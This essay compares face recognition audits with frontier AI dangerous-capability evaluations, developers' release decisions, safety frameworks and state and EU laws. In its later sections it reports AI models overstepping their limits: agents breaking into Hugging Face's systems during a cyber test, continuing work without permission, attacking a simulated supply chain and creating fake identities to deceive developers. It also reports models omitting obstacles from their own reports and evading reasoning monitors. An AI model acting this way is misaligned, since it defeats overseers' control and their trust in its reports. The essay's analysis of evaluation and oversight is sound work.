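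In each case, 100 people on the list and a million other people walk past the cameras. The test scores are the same for both lists. The table uses the two rates of correct identification from the Essex studies, 50.7 and 89 per cent, and two rates of false alerts from NPL's report.

| Correct identification rate | False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
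|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.7% | 1 in 5,700 | 51 | 175 | 22% |
| 50.7% | 1 in 57,000 | 51 | 18 | 74% |
| 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 89 | 175 | 34% |
| 89% | 1 in 57,000 | 89 | 18 | 84% |

(Both false alert rates are for the same software with watchlists of different lengths, and the table borrows them as realistic values for a worse and a better system. A list of only 100 faces would produce about one false alert per million people, so the 100 here are best thought of as the people from a longer list who happen to walk past.)

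With the list of violent offenders, the system in the bottom row is better than the one in the top row, because the police find 38 more offenders and wrongly flag 158 fewer people.

With the protest list, the 38 extra identifications are the harm. If only the correct identification rate improves, the result is worse, because 38 more people come to police attention for doing something lawful and no bystander is better off. If the false alert rate improves as well, the 158 bystanders who avoid a false alert count in the better system's favour. That system still does more harm overall than the weaker one if identifying a protester is more than about four times as bad as wrongly flagging a bystander.

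In many cases, a correct alert probably does a protester more harm than a false one. A false alert may lead to an awkward minute with an officer. A correct one gives the police a record of where a named person was, which they could use for years. Other protesters may also stay at home next time if they believe the cameras work. But the difference in harm varies, and false alerts can do more damage than they first appear to. NPL notes that a false alert may also log the person on the watchlist as present at a place they never visited. Someone on a protest list could then have a police record of attending a second demonstration when they didn't.

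An auditor could not tell from the scores which list the police had loaded. In practice the scores might differ a little, because a force would probably have worse photographs of protesters than of people it had arrested. NPL also warns that a watchlist's demographic make-up can affect how false alerts vary between groups. But these effects come from the faces and the photographs, and the reason for putting someone on the list does not affect the match.

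Essex Police makes a similar point to reassure the public. It says that crime data and intelligence determine who goes on its watchlists, so the algorithm doesn't "target" individuals. This describes the software fairly, but it also means that tests of the software provide no evidence about whether the watchlists contain the right people. The force doesn't normally collect demographic data on its watchlists, so even a simple check of who is on them would take extra work.

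### What *Saving Face* found

By 2020, several legislative proposals treated audits of face recognition as a way to certify it. Raji, Gebru and colleagues argued against this use of audits in *Saving Face* (2020), although some of them had carried out the best-known audits. One of these, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested how well commercial software classified the gender of people with different skin types.

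For the new study, the researchers built a benchmark called CelebSET from photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four groups: darker-skinned men, darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. Each person appeared in ten smiling and ten non-smiling photographs. In October 2019 the researchers ran the images through software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, and compared accuracy across the four groups on five tasks.

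Earlier audits had publicly tested Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers, and both companies had since released new versions. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai's. The table gives the gap in accuracy between each company's best and worst group, in percentage points.

| Company | Gender | Age | Naming the celebrity | Smile | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
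| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Microsoft's gap in classifying gender amounts to one wrong answer in 1,600 photographs. In classifying age, its software did almost 30 points worse for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women. The researchers suggest that audits may give companies an incentive to improve only on the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

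The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Estimating age is harder than classifying gender (Amazon got only 58 per cent of ages right, even with an eight-year margin), so there was more room for a large gap. The groups also differed in age, averaging 37 for the darker-skinned women and 32 for the lighter-skinned women, which the researchers acknowledge makes the cause of a gap hard to identify. The most useful comparison is with Clarifai, because Microsoft and Amazon did much worse than it on age. If they had simply been more careful about bias in general, they should have beaten it there as well.

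Testing more tasks would help with the measurement problem described so far, but Raji and colleagues also warn that an audit can normalise a task that is harmful in itself. They give the example of gender classification. Software that assigns everyone to one of two genders can reinforce stereotypes even when it is right, and it has no correct answer for a non-binary person. Microsoft and Amazon had come closest to perfection on a task that perhaps software should not do at all, because the audits gave them a reason to improve it but not to drop it.

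The study describes further problems with running audits:

- A benchmark can miss choices that a company made during development. Among the celebrities whose ethnicity the researchers could establish, 37 per cent of those in Microsoft's data were White, compared with 75 per cent of those Clarifai's software could name. CelebSET's accuracy figures reveal nothing about this.
- Balancing a dataset can put more of the privacy risk on minorities. Black people appeared in only about 7 per cent of the source photographs, so each of their images was twice as likely to end up in CelebSET as an image of a White person.
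- Sorting people into groups such as "darker-skinned women" makes a comparison possible, but loses much of what those people actually experience.
- Publicity can make the next audit harder. After earlier audits had named them, IBM removed face recognition from its public service and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall, although business customers might still have been using the software.

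Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be a reason to delay or stop a deployment, but can't by itself justify deploying a system. They think a proper evaluation should begin by questioning the use and include the benchmark as one component. They call CelebSET a "very low bar" and say that an audit shouldn't by itself be the condition for a moratorium. Banning a system only until its error rates improve implies that error rates were the whole problem. The tests behind Essex's pause and restart didn't assess whether the purpose was acceptable.

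Campaigners often object both that police face recognition is inaccurate and that it would be wrong even if it were accurate. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes police use "whether it is fully accurate or not". It then supports a ban with reports of officers arresting the software's most likely match without investigating first. Big Brother Watch calls everyday police use "authoritarian, inaccurate, and ineffective". Errors provide vivid cases and are easier to prove than authoritarianism. But a better algorithm would answer only the charge of inaccuracy, and campaigners who have relied mainly on that charge may then struggle to explain why they still object.

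### Why accuracy still matters morally

Accuracy is more than a technical matter, because a system's failures can harm people. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that critics of AI too often assume that the products work. They analysed 283 reported cases in which a failure of the technology had caused harm. In one well-known case, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a false face recognition match. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

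One argument is that evaluators should establish whether a product works before weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. If it works, people can debate whether the benefits justify the drawbacks, but if it doesn't, there are no benefits to weigh. Some tasks are impossible however good the engineering is. For instance, there is no plausible connection between the shape of a face and "criminality", so no amount of training data will produce a system that detects it.

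Internal and external standards are hard to separate neatly. Scanning a crowd intrudes on everyone in it, so the police need a reason to do it. If the cameras don't find the people the police are looking for, the scanning can't be necessary, and even a small intrusion is disproportionate when it brings no benefit. The poor results of the early London trials therefore counted against them on moral as well as technical grounds.

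The objection succeeds, but it makes the external standard depend on the internal one in only one direction. A bad enough score can show that an intrusive use is wrong, but a good score can't show that it is right, because accuracy serves the user's purpose, good or bad. Each extra identification strengthens the case for the cameras when they are used with the list of violent offenders, and the case against them when they are used with the protest list. Someone has to judge the purpose before they can tell whether a good score counts for or against the use.

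Poor performance becomes a moral objection when a system is imposed on people who didn't agree to it, or when somebody relies on a false claim that it works. A phone that fails to recognise its owner half the time is irritating, but selling it wrongs nobody if the buyer knew about the problem and can type in a passcode instead.

Whether a system "works" also depends on what it is meant to achieve. The tests of Essex's cameras measured how well the software matched faces, but the police want to find particular people, and ultimately to prevent or solve crimes. Software could match every face correctly and still contribute little, for example if officers already knew where to find most of the people on the list. A benchmark score is therefore not enough to answer the functionality objection, because a use can be necessary only if it achieves its aim.

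A test cannot determine how accurate a system needs to be. A system that finds 51 of 100 violent offenders misses almost half of them, but that may be good enough if the police have no other way to find them. The same rate would be a weak justification for scanning a million faces to find shoplifters whose addresses the police already have.

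## What dangerous-capability evaluations test and how they affect release

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure how much a frontier model would help someone with a harmful goal, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Testers of face recognition software, by contrast, can measure how well it matches faces without considering why someone is searching for them. The more a frontier model would help with the harmful goal, the stronger the case for adding safeguards or holding back its release.

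Developers release models based on dangerous-capability evaluations, even though such tests seem hard to mistake for permission. They usually do so after finding either that the model falls below a capability threshold or that it has reached the threshold but has adequate safeguards.

### From a threat model to a finding

The procedure has five steps. OpenAI's cyber evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, illustrate each step and what can go wrong.

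Developers begin with a threat model, an account of how a model could contribute to severe harm. They usually write it with experts in the field. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. The model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

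A threat model can leave out the kind of attack that occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious user was involved, so a threat model built only around malicious users would have missed this attack. For Astra, OpenAI planned for both a malicious user and a model that attacks something without authorisation.

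Testers next choose proxy tasks, because they can't let a model attack a real hospital network. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough order, from cheap tests to expensive ones. Testers often start with benchmarks. If the results are inconclusive, they look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that most attackers lack, and check whether the model supplies it. The most demanding tests simulate much of an attack from start to finish.

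One of OpenAI's proxies was ExploitBench, in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training (contamination), so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. That was a sensible fix, but all 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model's skill at attacking browsers could differ greatly from its skill at attacking other targets, such as power stations.

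Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They give it suitable tools, try different instructions and often switch off its safeguards, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. OpenAI's published results on the V8 flaws came from a version with wider cyber access than ordinary users get. The default version might have scored lower just because it refused more often.

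Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and so can chance. A model with a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent on an exploit would still fail all 30 attempts in a test about one time in 20, and a criminal could run it a thousand times. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

In the fourth step, the developer compares the results with its capability threshold. The threshold is usually stated in words rather than as a number, so someone has to judge whether the evidence meets it. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. Astra had built a series of exploits that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying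 computer. It had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

These results are alarming, but the first description of the Critical level refers to *many* critical systems, and there is no formula for deciding whether a browser and an operating system are enough. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, but another developer could have reported from the same evidence that its model was still below the Critical level.

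The procedure ends with an argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an inability argument, that the model lacks the dangerous capability, from a control argument, that safeguards would prevent harm even though the model has it. Developers can add an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. After OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, it could no longer use the inability argument for cyberattacks.

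Part of OpenAI's case for the safeguards was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's rules. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence, including classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, so 8.5 per cent isn't the chance of a successful attack. The case for release depends on how well all the layers work together against a persistent attacker, and the refusal rate measures only one of them.

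### Why a weak test favours release

Because a high score counts against release, a badly run test can help the developer. If the National Physical Laboratory had pointed its cameras away from people, Corsight's software would have found nobody and failed. But if a cyber tester gives a model broken tools, the model will find no flaws, and its developer can report the result as reassuring. Essex Police's rule tying its match threshold to bias tests has the same weakness.

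Developers don't always want low scores, though. OpenAI's launch statement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's 100 per cent score on ExploitBench alongside its results in mathematics and computer use, as evidence of the product's quality. Two days earlier, OpenAI had cited the same score as an example of the abilities that called for stronger safeguards.

### How a warning turns into clearance

Under a rule quoted by METR, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level, the one below Critical, until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The rule prohibits some releases but does not determine whether OpenAI should release any other model.

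A company that has spent a fortune on a model already intends to sell it. When an evaluation finding removes the last formal obstacle, the company usually releases the model. The finding then looks like the reason for the decision, although it doesn't show that the company should release the model. OpenAI came close to treating such a finding as approval when it wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its framework.

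A developer can also clear a model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report on testing published with the model, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

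This saves a lot of work, and repeating an expensive trial for a weaker model makes little sense. But if the judgement about Fable 5 was wrong, the mistake carries over to every model whose assessment relies on it. A model that is no more capable than Fable 5 overall may still be better at one dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum mentions this possibility and suggests asking experts to look for such cases.

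Even a correct finding that a model is below the capability thresholds covers only the harms in the threat model. Suppose an interior ministry wants a model to read protesters' posts and suggest names for a watchlist. The task does not involve pathogens or software exploits, so a model far below the biological and cyber thresholds could still do it very well. The finding would therefore have no bearing on whether the ministry should have the model.

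### Three decisions in September 2026

| Model | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reached one chemical and biological threshold but not the next | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reached the Critical level for cyber capability | Released with restricted cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short in internal alignment tests | Withheld |

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 when Anthropic released it.

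A model that falls short of CB-2 can still be harmful. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reached the same two findings but called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model crossed the highest threshold in the company's framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. It warned everyone else that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

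OpenAI did not breach its framework by releasing a "Critical" model. METR's excerpts show that the Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as before release, but doesn't prohibit release. The evaluation led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. It had improved at persisting with difficult tasks.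 OpenAI apparently had trouble making a model more persistent without also making it more likely to overstep its instructions.

The developer stopped this release because of tests that measured how the model behaved, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The decision is good evidence that a developer will hold back a product because of a test result. It is weaker evidence that crossing a dangerous-capability threshold will prevent a release, since GPT-6 Astra had crossed one and gone on sale.

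OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that both reached the Critical level for cyber capability and the High level for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems.

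In a test on recently disclosed flaws in V8 and Chrome, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model could attack a fully protected target or solve any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI responded by tightening the default restrictions, which it acknowledged made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

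The alignment results were mixed. When reporting on their work, both models left out obstacles they had encountered more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, and OpenAI then adjusted what they would refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such monitoring was one of the safeguards in OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra.

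OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting, yet it released GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar problem. The two decisions may well be consistent, since OpenAI found the newer models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and exceeding authorised limits may have been the more serious fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders would struggle to work out from these two cases what standard a model must meet for release.

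### Who sets the threshold and who can move it

AI developers write their own capability thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews and approves the threat models that the thresholds are based on. By contrast, Virginia's legislature set the score that face recognition used by police must reach, and a vendor with a disappointing result can't change it.

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Under the earlier version that METR reviewed, each capability threshold had a matching set of required safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher one was the ability to substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

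The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) focuses less on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company must discuss how the new model affects the previous report.

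A practical reason to move away from yes-or-no thresholds was that the tests had stopped giving a clear "no". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, describes a task on which the warning level was a 100-fold speed-up and the model achieved 427-fold in one experimental set-up. The post criticises Anthropic for then basing its finding on autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 people inside the company and on qualitative impressions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that the process behind it was breaking down.

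An overall assessment can take account of evidence that a fixed threshold would exclude. For example, in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber evaluations. But an overall assessment is harder to check. Anyone can see whether a company kept a promise to apply certain safeguards after a certain result, while a critic of an overall assessment can only say that they would have weighed the evidence differently.

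Developers can use their discretion to be more cautious as well as less. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work. *Section 1: Introduction*, another part of the same online summary, attributes the restriction to the model's cyber capabilities and says the policy didn't require it.

Anthropic's later rewording of the CB-2 threshold, in version 3.3 of the policy, is harder to defend. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new biological or chemical weapon.

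Anthropic called this a clarification in its system card for Opus 4.8 but a revision in the policy itself, as thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He also argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and he seems to be right. A model that could replace a world-leading specialist would surely be a significant help to a weapons team, but a model could be a significant help in many other ways without replacing one. Anthropic could reply that a more specific threshold is easier to apply, and that most weapons teams are held back by a lack of scarce expertise. Those would be reasons to define the danger more strictly, but fewer models would still count as dangerous.

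The change mattered within weeks. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 while also saying that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Those two statements would have been harder to reconcile under the earlier wording. (They wouldn't necessarily have conflicted, because help that is useful to a rich group may be useless to one with less equipment.)

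### What the published frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

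The low scores partly reflect the standard used. Airlines have had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers accept that a young industry would do worse, so they also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, on each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audit and who makes decisions | 20% | 75% |
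| Treatment of risks through safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Overall, this imaginary company would score 54 per cent, three times the median. It's hard to argue that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where developers could copy practices from other industries without waiting for better science. Yet seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

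The evaluation procedure depends on clearly defined thresholds. All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development, so a developer could decide not to act without clearly breaking its commitment.

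Some frameworks also measure risk relative to what competitors have released. If every developer did this, each could conclude that its own model added little danger beyond the others', even as all their models became more dangerous. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing the model's help with that of tools available in 2021, so rivals' new releases don't raise the baseline.

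These scores describe documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that some of the scoring was subjective, so a framework that scored 34 per cent isn't twice as safe as one that scored 17 per cent. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite. The assessment's most useful finding here is that outsiders often can't predict from a framework what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it did what it said. California and the EU now refer to such frameworks in their rules, which makes vague wording more of a problem.

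### What outside evaluators get to see

Developers increasingly cite outside evaluations as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

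With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything inside the model and retrain it. Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, which makes it hard to tell whether a model did poorly because it lacks the ability or because the prompts failed to elicit it.

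Evaluators who know what the developer's own tests found and how the safeguards work can concentrate on the gaps. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix mistakes and rerun the tests. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both missed and exaggerated capabilities, so developers could benefit too.

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or safeguard details that would help an attacker, and supervising outsiders takes up staff time, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures other industries already use, such as secure reading rooms, expiring accounts and a staff member who handles evaluators' requests.

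One proposal has three levels of access for evaluators. The lowest, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. The highest, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. By that standard, a developer that treats an outside test as clearance to release a model should give its evaluators the highest level of access. Evaluators who have less than a week have very little time to establish that a model *can't* do something.

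Outside tests can also contradict the developer's own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a very hard cyber task would attack the security systems around it instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and found the opposite ranking. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers, and in some tests it continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute stressed that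 the attacks were simulated and that OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use.

Both results could be accurate, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI had designed its test around an incident it already knew about, and had focused Astra's training on respecting the kind of restrictions used in the test. Microsoft's and Amazon's face software showed a similar pattern. There was almost no gap between groups on the task that auditors had publicised, but a large gap in estimating age.

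## What laws and auditors do with evaluation results

OpenAI's own test and the UK AI Security Institute's test ranked the same two models in opposite orders, and no regulator had to decide which result counted before GPT-6 Astra went on sale. As of December 2026, none of the main frontier AI laws in the EU or the US states requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model, so a good evaluation result doesn't serve as legal permission. A bad result can stop a release, but usually only if the developer has promised to withhold the model in that case.

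| Regime | Can a bad result forbid release? | What the developer must disclose | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if the Commission intervenes or the developer's own criteria rule release out | A report to the EU's AI Office, under the code | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework does | A public summary | Optional |
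| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only if the developer's framework does | A public summary | Optional |
| Illinois's SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | Only if the developer's framework does | A public summary | Compulsory every year |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (phased in by 2029) | No | Nothing further | Optional, under state rules for auditors |
| White House accord | No | Nothing by law | Promised by the companies |

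Only the EU rules and SB 53 bind developers so far. Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September, just after California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They have to notify the European Commission of each model, but they don't have to wait for a response before releasing it.

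The Commission can act afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A bad result can therefore lead to a model's removal from the European market, but only if officials decide to pursue it.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set their own limits on how much of each risk is acceptable, and commit not to release a model that exceeds them. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, so they can't ignore surveillance. But they consider it as a possible effect of the model across the EU, and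 the code doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether a particular interior ministry should have access.

### California, New York and the White House

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

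Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but covered developers now have a legal duty to keep them. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe, in a framework, its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy. The law doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the developer has to withhold it, so a framework could cover all ten subjects without ever ruling out a release.

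The developer can also rewrite its framework. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which no official has to accept. As the rule is worded, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under it and announce the change three weeks later, though the summary it has to publish at release might well reveal the change. Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold looks like the kind of change this rule was meant to cover.

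SB 53 comes closest to addressing purpose where it requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether those uses are acceptable. The catastrophic risks that developers must manage are limited to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model escaping control. An interior ministry's use of a model to compile a watchlist of protesters would fall outside that definition.

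The law does make exceptions for one customer, the federal government, which has the greatest power to watch people. It excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

New York came closer to a prohibition. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that ban with duties much like California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized".

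The only federal arrangement is the accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September. Under it, the companies are to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it by releasing a model against its auditor's advice would not be breaking the law.

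### Which standard the auditor applies

An audit could in principle supply the independent judgement that these disclosure laws lack, but how much depends on the rules the auditor applies. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write, whereas frontier AI developers have written many of the rules that an auditor would check them against.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. The auditor must have relevant experience and access to all necessary materials. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors also assess internal controls, and developers must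 publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

Lawyers describe the audit's standard slightly differently. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a narrower audit that covers only the Act's requirements for frameworks. The difference would matter if, say, a developer reported an incident late. It matters less for release decisions, because under both descriptions the auditor would assess those against the framework, and the developer chooses the thresholds in it.

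Suppose two developers run the same trial and find that novices complete a dangerous task three times as often with the model as without it. The first has promised to withhold any model that at least doubles the success rate, and the second any model that raises it at least fivefold. Both release their models. An auditor who checks each company against its own promise must report the first for a breach and can pass the second, although the two models are equally dangerous. The first company could avoid a bad report next year by raising its threshold.

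Such an audit judges the developer on its own terms in a second sense, because it accepts the developer's pass mark as well as the task. A face recognition test also accepts the task the police have set, but the police force doesn't assess its own results.

There is still a decent case for auditing AI companies against their own safety frameworks. A company about to miss a launch date has a strong incentive to reinterpret an inconvenient promise, and an outsider with access to internal records can catch it doing so. Legislators would also struggle to write good thresholds, since AI capabilities change faster than statutes. The frameworks are public, so customers and rivals can see which company has promised least. But SaferAI's researchers found that the commitments in most frameworks are vague, and an auditor can hardly find a breach of a vague commitment.

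California's two new laws regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one. From 2029, nobody may sell a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state, according to the law's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't assess their own work, and a developer's former employees must wait a year before auditing work they were responsible for there. Auditors must follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but these standards cover how to carry out the audit and don't set a required level of safety for the model.

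The auditor must report whether the developer has followed the "internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope. Covered audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, that law includes SB 53, which requires them to comply with the frameworks they wrote, so part of the standard is the developer's own. The auditor must also list any gaps in the evidence or access, which would help readers judge the result. However, the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require the developer to publish it.

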